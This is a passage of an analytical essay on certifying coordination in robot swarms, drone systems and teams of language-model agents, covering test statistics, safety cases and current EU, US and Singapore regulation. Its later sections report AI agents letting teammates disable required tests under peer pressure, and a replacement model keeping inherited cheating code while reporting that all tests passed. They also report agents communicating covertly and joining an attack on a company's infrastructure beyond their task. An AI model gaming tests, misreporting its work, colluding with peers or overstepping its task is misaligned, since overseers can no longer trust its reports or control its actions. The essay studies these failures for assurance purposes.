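A sceptic can accept all of this but say it doesn't matter, because scientists do very well with loosely defined terms. Antoine Lavoisier called a substance an element if nobody had yet broken it down, so the list of elements depended on chemists' skill. When Bridgman criticised general relativity for using concepts that nobody could measure directly, Einstein replied that not every statement in a theory has to be testable in that way. Bridgman himself accepted concepts that nobody could measure directly, including the stress inside a solid body. Cronbach and Meehl thought that psychologists would know precisely what anxiety is only when they had discovered all the laws that involve it. Philosophers even disagree about what measurement is.

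The sceptic is right that research on swarms should not wait for philosophers to agree on what coordination is. An early definition could have excluded cases that turned out to be important.

However, the definition of coordination is less settled than this comparison suggests. Lavoisier's definition was provisional, but it gave chemists a procedure, and two chemists who both failed to break down a substance would agree to call it an element for the time being. Physicists who disagree about the meaning of temperature still expect the same reading from a kitchen thermometer. But even in a case as simple as two robots on timers, whether the robots are coordinated depends on which definition is used. An inspector has to decide whether the robots may enter the building even if researchers leave that question open for years.

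## Certifying robot swarms and other engineered teams

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi et al., 2020) defines certification as an independent body's check that a system complies with regulations. An inspector's decision on whether robots may enter a building is often a certification decision. The certifying body compares evidence, such as test results or a mathematical proof, with a stated requirement. Certification is a legal rather than a scientific decision, so the body needs a definition of coordination only if the requirement uses the word.

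Swarms are hard to fit into this process. A robot swarm is a group of fairly simple robots that respond to their neighbours and surroundings, usually without a central controller. Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022), in *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, point out that engineers can specify each robot in the conventional way, but the swarm's performance depends on emergent behaviour that nobody programs directly. (This is the ordinary engineering sense of "emergent", which does not require synergy.)

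Suppose every robot in a cloakroom backs away from people and steers clear of other robots, and each passes its own tests. When a crowd arrives, the robots all retreat to the only empty corner and block the fire exit, even though each robot is still following its specification. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023) note in *AERoS* that the existing international standards for service and industrial robots cover individual robots, not hazards that arise only in the swarm.

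### Rewriting "coordinate" as a testable requirement

Suppose a contract says that "the swarm shall coordinate to keep the exit clear". Two testers could disagree about whether a three-second blockage counts, or whether robots on timers are coordinating. A testable version, with invented numbers, might be:

- **Robots:** there are 20, and up to two of them may have lost all communication.
- **Blocking time:** the marked exit zone never contains a robot for more than 5 seconds at a time.
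- **Environment:** the floor is dry and level, and up to 15 people are present.
- **Success rate:** the swarm meets the limit in at least 99% of 30-minute runs.

A tester can check the success rate by running the swarm 300 times. If the true rate were 99% and the runs were independent, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A lower true rate would make that chance smaller. So 300 runs without a failure support a success rate of at least 99% at 95% confidence.

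One failure in the 300 runs would invalidate this result. A test that allows one failure needs 473 runs. The tester has to choose which test to use in advance, because adding runs until the result looks good would make the calculation wrong. A swarm that meets the requirement can also fail the 300-run test. One that succeeds 99.5% of the time would complete all 300 runs without a failure only about 22% of the time.

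Even a 99% success rate may be too low. A cloakroom open ten hours a day has 20 half-hour periods, so a 1% failure rate would mean a blocked exit about every five days. Supporting a rate of 99.9% would take about 3,000 runs without a failure.

The result also holds only for the conditions tested. If the robots start every run in the same places, 300 runs may be little better evidence than one, as with the StarCraft teams that won without seeing the enemy. 300 runs with 15 people in the room are also weak evidence of how the robots will perform with 40.

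The rewritten requirement no longer requires coordination. Robots on timers could pass, and so could 20 robots parked against the far wall. A robot could also pass by repeatedly entering the exit zone for four seconds and leaving for one, all evening. The requirement also doesn't cover a third failed radio, a wet floor or a visitor who pushes a robot into the doorway. Setting a minimum number of deliveries and a limit on total blocking time could close some of these gaps. But if the client wants robots that respond to one another, the tester still has to intervene, for example by blocking one of them.

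### What regulators would have to specify

Like the parked robots, an automated air traffic controller could prevent collisions by keeping every aircraft on the ground. Fisher and colleagues therefore want regulators to state how busy a system will be, for example by setting a maximum wait for take-off in safe conditions. They also want regulators to state which rules the system must obey, which emergent behaviours they expect and which outcomes would be bad. Listing bad outcomes is difficult because people leave obvious things unsaid. For example, a pilot will notice if a wing comes off, but engineers have to design software to recognise it.

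Certifiers often assume that they can list every hazard in advance and that the list will not change during the system's life. Fisher and colleagues argue that this assumption becomes doubtful when robots work in unpredictable surroundings or keep learning after release.

For jobs that people already do, they suggest starting from the human licence and asking what it tests and what it assumes. Some tests would have to change. A written exam can show that a person understands the rules of the air, but a program could memorise the answers without being able to apply them, so the certifier should test it in realistic situations instead. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) similarly adapts the basic course for trainee controllers into "Machine Basic Training" and keeps people involved in the assessment, because good controlling practice is hard to reduce to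 numbers. This seems sensible for one artificial controller but is less helpful for a swarm, because most human licences certify individuals.

Fisher and colleagues also divide a system's decisions into three layers, so that certifiers can check each with suitable methods:

- The reactions layer handles immediate control, such as steering round an obstacle.
- The rules layer follows regulations, such as staying out of the exit zone.
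- The principles layer decides when to break a rule, perhaps by entering the zone to let a paramedic past.

They want requirements to be divided in the same way, some for the whole system and others for its parts. "Stay out of the exit zone" is easy to divide, because the swarm complies if every robot does. "Fewer than 10% of the robots may stand still" is hard to divide, because a robot that can sense only its neighbours cannot tell whether the swarm is complying.

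### The AERoS process

AERoS is a process for building a safety case for a swarm, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the swarm is acceptably safe for a stated use. Abeywickrama and colleagues adapted it from guidance on machine learning and illustrated it with robots that store and fetch coats at public events. The process has six stages, and developers can return to earlier ones when they find a problem.

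1. **Scoping.** Developers describe the swarm, its surroundings and the hazards, such as a blocked path. They then state what the swarm must do to be safe, whatever method produces its behaviour.
2. **Safety requirements.** They turn these statements into numbers for performance, adaptability, human safety and the environment. An expert reviews the numbers, and simulations check whether they are realistic.
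3. **Data.** They decide which conditions to test, what to measure and what each robot can know. In the example, robots can exchange data only within 5 metres.
4. **Designing the behaviour.** They write or evolve rules for individual robots and test whether the swarm does its job.
5. **Verification.** They check the swarm against the safety requirements. Physical tests or simulations suit a faulty wheel, which is hard to model mathematically, while a probabilistic model suits the question of how long robots stand still.
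6. **Deployment.** They install the behaviour in the real system, record where reality may differ from the tests, and try the swarm in realistic situations with a way to shut it all down.

At each stage, developers also fill in a template that links safety claims to evidence. The completed templates make up the safety case.

The second stage is the most useful for defining coordination because it replaces the word with things a tester can measure. In normal operation, for example, the swarm must have less than one collision a day at over 0.5 metres per second. Fewer than 10% of its robots may be stationary (unmoved for more than 10 seconds) outside the delivery area. Other requirements limit how much the swarm's performance may decline when 10% of the robots lose communication or when half the wheels fail on 50% of the robots.

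However, exact numbers can still be impractical. One requirement is that lost communication in 10% of the swarm must increase serious collisions by less than 0.1%. Since the swarm must already have less than one such collision a day, the permitted increase is less than one extra collision in 1,000 days, which no realistic physical test could detect. Another requirement restricts the swarm to places where people carry devices that report their location to the robots, which would be hard to arrange at an event with 10,000 visitors. This is also the only safety requirement that Abeywickrama and colleagues did not check in simulation.

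AERoS also doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. It requires developers to repeat simulations "a sufficient number of times" for the results to represent typical use. A calculation like the one for 300 runs could supply the number, but developers would still have to justify the success rate and the conditions. Abeywickrama and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet applied the whole process to a single swarm, and that the process does not cover robots that learn individually.

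### Combining models, simulations and real robots

Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, tested part of the cloakroom example in several ways. Five robots searched a square room, 3.7 metres on each side, for three platforms that carried coats. No robot was allowed to enter a red zone around the fire exit, and at most one could be in the amber zone around it. The robots moved largely at random while avoiding obstacles.

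The researchers ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator, 10 in a more realistic one and 5 with physical robots, each lasting 200 seconds. They also used model checking, which searches every possible course of events in a mathematical model for one that breaks a requirement. Their model tracked how many robots were searching, picking up, dropping off or avoiding something.

All the methods found that the swarm violated the exit requirement. The table shows how long a robot was in the red zone. It also shows the success rate that the same number of trials would have supported at 95% confidence if none had failed.

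| Method | Trials | Time in the red zone, out of 200 seconds | Success rate supported if no trial had failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | 1,000 | 14 | 99.7% |
| Realistic simulation | 10 | 46 | 74% |
| Physical robots | 5 | 73 | 55% |

This is good evidence that the swarm was unsafe, because a single real violation is enough to prove it. The same test design would give much weaker evidence that a swarm was safe. Results from the simple simulator could support a claim of a high success rate only for simulated robots, and the physical robots spent about five times as long in the red zone. Five physical trials are too few to show safety, but Abeywickrama and colleagues say that such tests cost too much to repeat many times.

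The methods are also less independent than they appear. The researchers filled in the mathematical model with averages from the simulations, so an unrealistic simulation would make the model checker's result unrealistic too. The cameras that tracked the physical robots sometimes lost them, such as when one was under a platform. The longest tracking gap was 22.8 seconds, more than four times the blocking limit in the 20-robot example.

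The researchers describe the blocked exit as emergent behaviour that could not be predicted from the robots' programs alone. That may be true of how often the exit is blocked, but they propose to fix the problem by putting a radio beacon at the exit and programming each robot to avoid it. If that works, the robots only needed to be able to recognise an exit to keep it clear, without coordinating as a swarm. A certifier should look for simple solutions like this before asking for evidence about the whole swarm.

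### Drone swarms and aviation rules in 2026

Certifiers can also require robots to keep checking their own safety while they work. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) tested this with eight drones outdoors. Twice a second, each drone calculated a box containing every position it could reach in the next four seconds and sent it to the others by radio. If a drone received a box that overlapped its own, it braked and hovered.

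The researchers then ordered the drones to fly to the same point. The drones detected all 140 forced collisions, on average 3.2 seconds before impact, although about 40% of their messages never arrived. The researchers had planned for this loss. If each message fails with probability 0.4, the chance that five in a row fail is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. This assumes that failures are independent, but interference could easily block several messages in a row.

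If the 140 attempts were independent, they would support a detection rate of about 97.9% at 95% confidence. But they came from only six swarm deployments, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. The swarm was also small. Phillips and colleagues calculated that each drone's computer could in theory handle a swarm of 3,968, but they expect the radio network to overload at a much smaller size. Of the 330 recent swarm papers they surveyed, only 8% included outdoor experiments, and only 1% tested more than three drones outdoors.

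In August 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published the main American proposal for routine drone flights, a set of rules for drones that fly beyond their operators' sight. The US Department of Transportation calls the rules "performance-based", which generally means that regulators specify results rather than designs. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, drones would fly no higher than 400 feet, and operators would need approval for each area. The FAA would also certify companies that provide drones with automated data services, including traffic management, according to *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, an analysis by the industry association AUVSI. In the example of the robots at the door, certifying these companies is closer to certifying the scheduler in version C than to certifying the behaviour that emerges from all the robots together.

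The proposal would also create a convention between drones and crewed aircraft. Aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to give way to drones in some circumstances (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The FAA reopened public consultation on this point in January 2026, and the Government Accountability Office later found gaps in the FAA's plans for preventing collisions between drones and crewed aircraft. The final rule was still under review on December 3, 2026, four days before its legal deadline.

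Companies also disagree about how drones should avoid one another. Aviation Week's *Drone Traffic Growth Raises Low-Altitude Deconfliction Challenges* reports that the delivery company Wing and the helicopter maker Robinson differ over strategic deconfliction, which means planning conflict-free routes before take-off, and dynamic deconfliction, which means adjusting routes in flight. A certifier can check a plan in advance, like the timetable in version D, but the plan helps only if aircraft keep to it. Adjusting in flight copes better with surprises, but certifying it requires evidence about how the aircraft respond to each other.

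### Testing an explicit coordination protocol

Coordination is easier to test when engineers put it in an identifiable part of the system, because a tester can switch that part off. *A Mutation Analysis-Based Approach for Testing Coordination Mechanisms in Multi-Agent Systems* (Boukelloul, Dehimi and colleagues, 2025) did this with a simulated air traffic control system. Twenty aircraft agents sent their routes to one controller agent, which told them to change altitude when their routes conflicted.

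The researchers first disabled the controller's instructions, which could have hidden conflicts. They then made a copy of the system, called a mutant, for every point on every route. Each mutant contained an error that appeared if another aircraft came too close at that point. A test that triggered the error "killed" the mutant.

They began with 100 random sets of routes and used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most effective tests, combines them and makes random changes. The best test in the first generation killed 1 of 427 mutants. After 150 generations, the best killed 428 of 519, or 82%. They then switched the controller back on and allowed it up to ten attempts to resolve the conflicts in each of 14 tests. The table shows five of these tests.

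| Conflicts without coordination | Resolved by the controller | Attempts | Researchers' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Excellent |
| 44 | 44 | 2 | Good |
| 57 | 57 | 7 | Acceptable |
| 166 | 164 | 10 | Failure |
| 428 | 417 | 10 | Failure |

In the hardest test, the controller resolved 97.4% of the conflicts. Boukelloul and colleagues present this as a success rate in their summary, but it counts as a "coordination failure" on their own scale because 11 conflicts remained. The scale seems a more appropriate measure for aircraft than the success rate. More attempts did not help. The controller had resolved 418 conflicts after its first attempt and 417 after its tenth, presumably because moving one aircraft could bring it into conflict with another.

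These figures do not predict how often the controller would fail in real traffic, because the genetic algorithm deliberately searched for difficult cases, which is a good way to find weaknesses. The simulation also required horizontal separations of 500 and 1,000 nautical miles, whereas the real minimums listed in the study are between 3 and 10. Such large separations produce conflicts that real controllers would never face, and may make some of them impossible to resolve by changing altitude alone.

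The 82% also doesn't measure the share of coordination faults that the tests can detect. In ordinary mutation testing, researchers insert faults into a program and check whether its tests detect them. Here, the mutants marked places where aircraft might conflict, and the controller's code stayed the same. To find out whether the tests can detect a faulty controller, researchers would have to insert faults into its code, for example by making it ignore one aircraft or send an instruction too late.

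Still, comparing the system with and without its controller shows what coordination contributes, which a count of conflicts in normal operation cannot. In the hardest test, the controller reduced the number of conflicts from 428 to 11. A tester could make the same comparison at the delivery robots' door by turning off the radio in version A or the scheduler in version C. In version E, where the robots rarely meet, there would be nothing to turn off. Swarms are also hard to test this way, because the rules that make each robot respond to its neighbours are often the same rules that make it move, and removing them would leave no working swarm to compare.

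## Testing and regulating groups of language-model agents

The simulated air traffic controller gave aircraft only one kind of instruction, a change of altitude, so a tester knew what its messages could contain. Language-model agents can write anything to one another. If one delivery robot tells another "I'll be at the door shortly", no specification fixes how long the second robot should wait. In *Beyond Component Testing*, a review of research on validating AI agents, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) argue that such language works as a contract between agents even though nobody has formally specified it, and that its meaning can change without warning. They think older methods for verifying multi-agent systems only partly apply to language-model agents, because those methods assume bounded programs and a finite vocabulary.

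The members of a group can also change. A developer may replace the model in one robot with a newer model, change nothing else, and find that the new model interprets "shortly" as ten minutes. The robot may also interact with agents that other companies run, such as one that books the building's lifts, and the robot's owner cannot inspect those agents' instructions.

### How many teams there are to test

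Suppose a company offers ten types of agent, and customers can build a team from any four, including several of the same type. The number of possible teams is

(13 × 12 × 11 × 10) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 715

For the cloakroom swarm, 300 runs without a failure supported a 99% success rate. If each team needs the same number of runs, the company needs 214,500 in total. If it also matters which agent fills which of four roles, there are 10⁴ = 10,000 arrangements.

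These tests also go out of date. If the company upgrades the model behind one type, at least one agent changes in 220 of the 715 teams. Adding an eleventh type creates 286 new teams.

Testing only the 55 possible pairs would miss any problem that arises in a team of four but not between any two of its members. The exclusive-or shows that such problems are possible, and experiments with language models show that they sometimes occur.

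### How safe agents can make an unsafe group

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) at Australia's Gradient Institute studied the simplest setting, in which one organisation controls all the agents. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, they argue that even in this setting a set of safe agents may not be safe as a group, and they describe six ways such a group can fail.

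| Failure mode | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | One agent makes a mistake, and others build on it |
| Communication failures | Agents misread messages, lose information or get stuck in a loop of conversation |
| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs |
| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce one another's errors instead of checking them independently |
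| Deficient theory of mind | An agent is wrong about what another knows, wants or will do |
| Mixed-motive dynamics | Each agent pursues a sensible objective, but the joint result is poor |

A tester can look for some of these in a single agent, for example by checking whether it gives in to scripted colleagues. Monoculture collapse can't be detected by testing agents one at a time. Suppose five agents review each payment, and tests show that each agent misses 10% of frauds. If their errors are independent, all five miss the same fraud with probability 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. If they run on the same model and always miss the same frauds, the probability is 10%. Each agent's test results are the same in both cases, so the tester can't use them to work out which group is safe.

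Reid and colleagues propose collecting several kinds of evidence, including simulations, records of real use and deliberate attacks, and exposing the agents to real consequences only in stages. They judge each method by its validity, which they take to include whether its results match what happens in real use. But their report does not define "coordination" exactly. In a note on language, they explain that they apply human terms such as "planning" and "coordinating" to agents as useful mental models. They say that an agent "plans" if it produces outputs that people would associate with planning in a human. If the same standard were applied to coordination, it would be hard to test, because two testers may disagree about what coordination looks like in people.

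### Pressure from larger teams

Wu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about conformity. Their Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark scores each model only on tasks it can solve alone when given all the facts, so a low score is more likely to reflect poor teamwork than a lack of ability. The leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed at least 93% of the tests that required them to resist unsafe pressure or report misconduct when they had one difficult teammate. The researchers then enlarged some of the teams.

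| What the model did wrong | Model | One other teammate | Sixteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let a teammate switch off a required software test | Claude Opus 5.5 | 22% | 43% |
| The same | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 11% |
| Allowed a forbidden fourth attempt to insert a breathing tube | GLM-5.3 | 19% | 42% |
| Checked only some teammates' logs, missed a deletion and made a claim about all of them | Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 | 0% | 74% |

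In the first three rows, all sixteen teammates backed the unsafe request. When fifteen of them stayed neutral, Opus 5.5 approved it in 8% of runs, so the teammates' support raised approval, not the size of the team. Approval roughly doubled with four teammates and changed little as more were added. Testers may not need very large teams to find this problem, but testing only pairs of agents would have missed it in Fable 5.1, which never approved a request from one teammate.

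GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon never approved the software request, regardless of team size. The test with one teammate gave the correct result for these models, but it gave the same result for Fable 5.1, for which it was wrong.

The failure in the last row probably has a different cause. The leading models reported the deletion whenever they opened the altered log, and further tests linked the failure to the amount of work under review. An agent with sixteen logs of its own to check might fail just as often. The result is still a reason to test at full size, but it isn't clear evidence of a fault in how agents interact. A program that tracks which logs the agent has opened could catch the failure.

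Because the difficult teammate follows a script, the benchmark measures only how one model behaves under controlled pressure. In a team of live agents, one might object to the request or argue for it more cleverly.

According to Wu and colleagues, OpenAI agents with no such script found a way to communicate during a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and joined an attack on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents recognised that this was outside their task. The evaluator METR attributed their participation partly to "a general inclination to help their 'peers'". The agents seem to have coordinated quite well, which is a reason not to treat a high coordination score as evidence of safety.

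### When another model takes over

A company may switch models in the middle of a job, for instance to save money on easier steps. The new model inherits the old one's messages and files. Wu and colleagues tested this by giving the new model sessions in which a weaker model had already cheated on a coding test, written a false record or gone along with misconduct. To pass, the new model had to check the work, repair it and tell the team.

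The leading models passed 81% of these tests, compared with 97% when they started the same tasks themselves. They failed 56 of 165 coding handovers, and in 44 of those failures the cheat was still in the final code. The model had often noticed the cheat. In one case, Claude Opus 5.5 took over code containing a line that returned a wrong answer to satisfy a faulty test. It called the test a typo, kept the line and reported that all the tests passed.

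Showing the new model exactly what its predecessor had changed reduced the number of runs in which edited test files survived from 17 of 18 to 1 of 18. It helped much less with another kind of cheating, code written specially to pass a faulty test, which survived in 16 of 24 runs instead of 22. The samples are small, but they suggest that a developer can't assume a replacement model will remove the cheating it inherits, even if it is the better model.

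A certificate for a team should therefore list the versions of the team's members and the changes that would invalidate the certificate. Mirto and colleagues call for similar conditions, under which evidence expires when the tools, memory or models behind it change. One upgrade might void the certificates of 220 teams at the company with ten types of agent. The company could retest them all, or argue that some are similar enough to share results, but then it would need evidence for the similarity.

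### What researchers have tested so far

Mirto and colleagues reviewed 262 studies from 2019 to March 2026, 47 of which were mainly about multi-agent validation. Of these, 36 built a benchmark, 10 proposed ways to monitor agents while they run, and 3 tested agents in a loop with a physical process; a study could count under more than one heading. None offered an assurance case, and none dealt with detecting change after release and deciding when to test again.

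The two zeros are weaker evidence than they appear, because the reviewers counted all of a study's methods under one main subject. If a study's central product was an assurance case, they classified it under regulation, even if the case was about a safety mechanism. A safety case for a robot swarm could therefore have been counted in another column. Also, only one person chose which studies to include, and the reviewers counted studies without judging their quality.

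The finding that studies rely on benchmarks is harder to dismiss, since it held when a second reviewer reclassified the studies. A benchmark can show that a team did well on a fixed set of tasks. But scores can vary between identical runs, and labelling schemes such as MAST show that a failed run can be hard to trace to one cause. A certifier also needs an argument that connects the score to a particular team in a particular workplace, and the review found little research on how to make such an argument.

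### What current rules treat as the thing to test

According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, neither the European Union's AI Act nor the draft technical standards meant to support it use "AI agent" as a legal category. The Act still covers agents because, as ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026) explains, they typically combine a general-purpose model with some form of interface, which is enough to make them AI systems.

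This leaves open how many systems a group contains. A company that sells four agents as one product could reasonably treat them as one system and test them together. If four companies each supply one agent, each agent may count as a separate system and be tested separately, with no test of the group. The Act does not define coordination, so it does not specify what a joint test would have to show.

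The EU also has a code of practice for general-purpose models. According to Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, it requires developers to evaluate a model's propensity for collusion and miscoordination. This requirement recognises the problem, but it treats collusion and miscoordination as traits of one model, when they depend on how agents interact. For example, the rules "north first" and "south first" clash at the delivery robots' door, but neither rule causes miscoordination by itself. A developer could report a model's results with a stated set of partners, but those results might not hold with others.

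The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Chatbots and other interactive systems must now tell people that they are dealing with AI, and AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* notes that official guidance names agents as an example of such systems. This duty does not cover how agents deal with one another. The Commission has described its thinking on regulating agents more generally as "only preliminary" and has sought outside help with evaluating their safety and security.

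In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started a programme on agent standards in February 2026. Its aims are interoperability, identity and security, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). These aims concern the connections between agents, specifically whether they can exchange data and prove who they are. They matter most when the agents belong to different owners. Agents that can identify each other can still work towards different goals.

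Singapore's guidance deals with groups of agents most directly. In January 2026, IMDA, the country's regulator for media and digital technology, defined agentic AI by its ability to plan over several steps. The May version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), instead describes software "consisting of one or multiple AI agents" that may work individually or collaboratively. It recommends testing agents "individually and together" and checking what happens to the others when an attacker compromises one. It also recommends monitoring after release, because some failures may appear only over time and under realistic conditions.

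The framework lists three ways for agents to fail together. Miscoordination includes agents interpreting a user's request differently. Conflict arises when, for example, a revenue-protection agent blocks refunds that a customer-service agent offers. Collusion covers behaviours that "appear coordinated" although nobody told the agents to collude. The framework gives clear examples but leaves its terms unclear. It attributes miscoordination failures to "bad communication or miscoordination", which is circular, and it does not explain how a tester would recognise apparent coordination. More detailed guidance may follow, since MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* announced that IMDA was also writing guidelines for testing agents.

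International standards often address an organisation's procedures instead. ISO 31000, a standard for managing risk, separates identifying what could happen, analysing how likely and serious it is, and evaluating whether the risk is acceptable. Reid and colleagues warn that AI researchers use "evaluation" to mean measuring what a model can do. A company can therefore evaluate its agents thoroughly in the researchers' sense without deciding whether the risk is acceptable. ISO 31000 applies to risks of any kind, so each organisation has to decide whether to examine a model, an agent or the whole group.

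### The case for agreeing on definitions first

One response is to settle the general words before anyone issues certificates:

1. If a rule requires agents to "coordinate" without defining the word, each company can choose a definition that its product meets.
2. Certificates that rest on different definitions cannot be compared.
3. So regulators should agree on a definition before they certify anything.

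Suppose a company advertises that its customer-service agents "coordinate seamlessly" without defining coordination. No test could refute the claim, because the company could count any behavior as coordination. If the agents exchange many messages, it can point to their communication. If they exchange none, it can credit an implicit understanding, and if two of them give a customer opposite answers, it can call that healthy debate.

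But a company can make its claim testable without defining coordination, so the conclusion does not follow. The company could promise that if one agent stops responding, another will take over its open cases within two minutes in at least 95% of trials. A tester could refute this promise, and 59 trials without a failure would support it at 95% confidence. The promise needs a precise meaning for "take over", but that is much easier to agree on than a definition of coordination.

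Waiting also has drawbacks, because companies are already using groups of agents and researchers have disagreed about the general terms for decades. A legal definition might be a bad one, and Goodhart's law suggests that developers would build agents to satisfy it anyway. It could also go out of date, which European legislators tried to avoid by defining "AI system" without reference to any particular design.

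New definitions don't reliably bring agreement either. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (Raza, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) defines agentic AI as *multi-agent* systems that run on language models, so a company with one agent would fall under Singapore's framework but outside this definition. The paper also proposes a Component Synergy Score for the quality of collaboration, but it includes no benchmark evaluations, so a regulator who put the score in a certificate now would not know what it predicts.

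### The case for certifying harms, limits and interfaces

Alternatively, a regulator could avoid the general terms and instead ban particular outcomes, limit what agents may do, and set standards for how they connect. For example, a payment system could refuse any transfer above £10,000 that a person has not approved.

A limit like this has a large advantage over testing. It holds for all 715 teams, even after an upgrade, because the payment system enforces it whatever the agents say to one another. For a similar reason, IMDA recommends blocking an agent's access to a tool rather than instructing the agent not to use it.

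But engineers have to set the limit for the group as a whole. If it applies to each transfer separately, four agents could send £9,000 each, or £36,000 in total, without anyone's approval. They might do this without planning it, because each was paying part of the same bill.

Limits can also remove much of the benefit of using agents. By default, the drug company MSD, one of IMDA's case studies, confines agents from outside suppliers to those suppliers' own platforms. This limits the spread of mistakes and avoids reliance on combinations that nobody has fully tested. But this default also rules out jobs that require an agent to work across several platforms.

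Interface standards have a similar gap. They can ensure that "I'll be at the door shortly" arrives intact from a robot that has proved its identity, but not that both robots understand it the same way. The eight-agent teams that failed on rounding exchanged messages about it without trouble. Engineers could make the robot's message testable by requiring an arrival time in seconds, but this approach would require them to foresee every subject on which a misunderstanding matters.

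Lists of harms are also incomplete, and some of the harms are described in general terms that still need defining. For example, a regulator who bans collusion between pricing agents has to say whether collusion means an agreement or a price above some level. A team that does nothing, like the robots parked in the cloakroom, would respect every limit, so a customer still needs a separate test of useful work.

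Neither approach covers who should test agents that belong to different companies. Reid and colleagues leave this case for future work, and IMDA notes that testing becomes harder when an organisation cannot inspect the other party's system. A hospital could require a supplier to record its agent's actions and give notice before changing the model. It could also test its own agent against a range of simulated suppliers, including hostile ones. But it could test the two real agents together only if the supplier agreed to a joint trial.

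For a regulator who has to act now, limits seem a better place to start than definitions, because two testers can check a spending cap even if they disagree about what coordination is. Definitions are needed most when a company sells coordination itself or a contract requires it. In those cases, whoever uses the word should have to name a test that the agents could fail.
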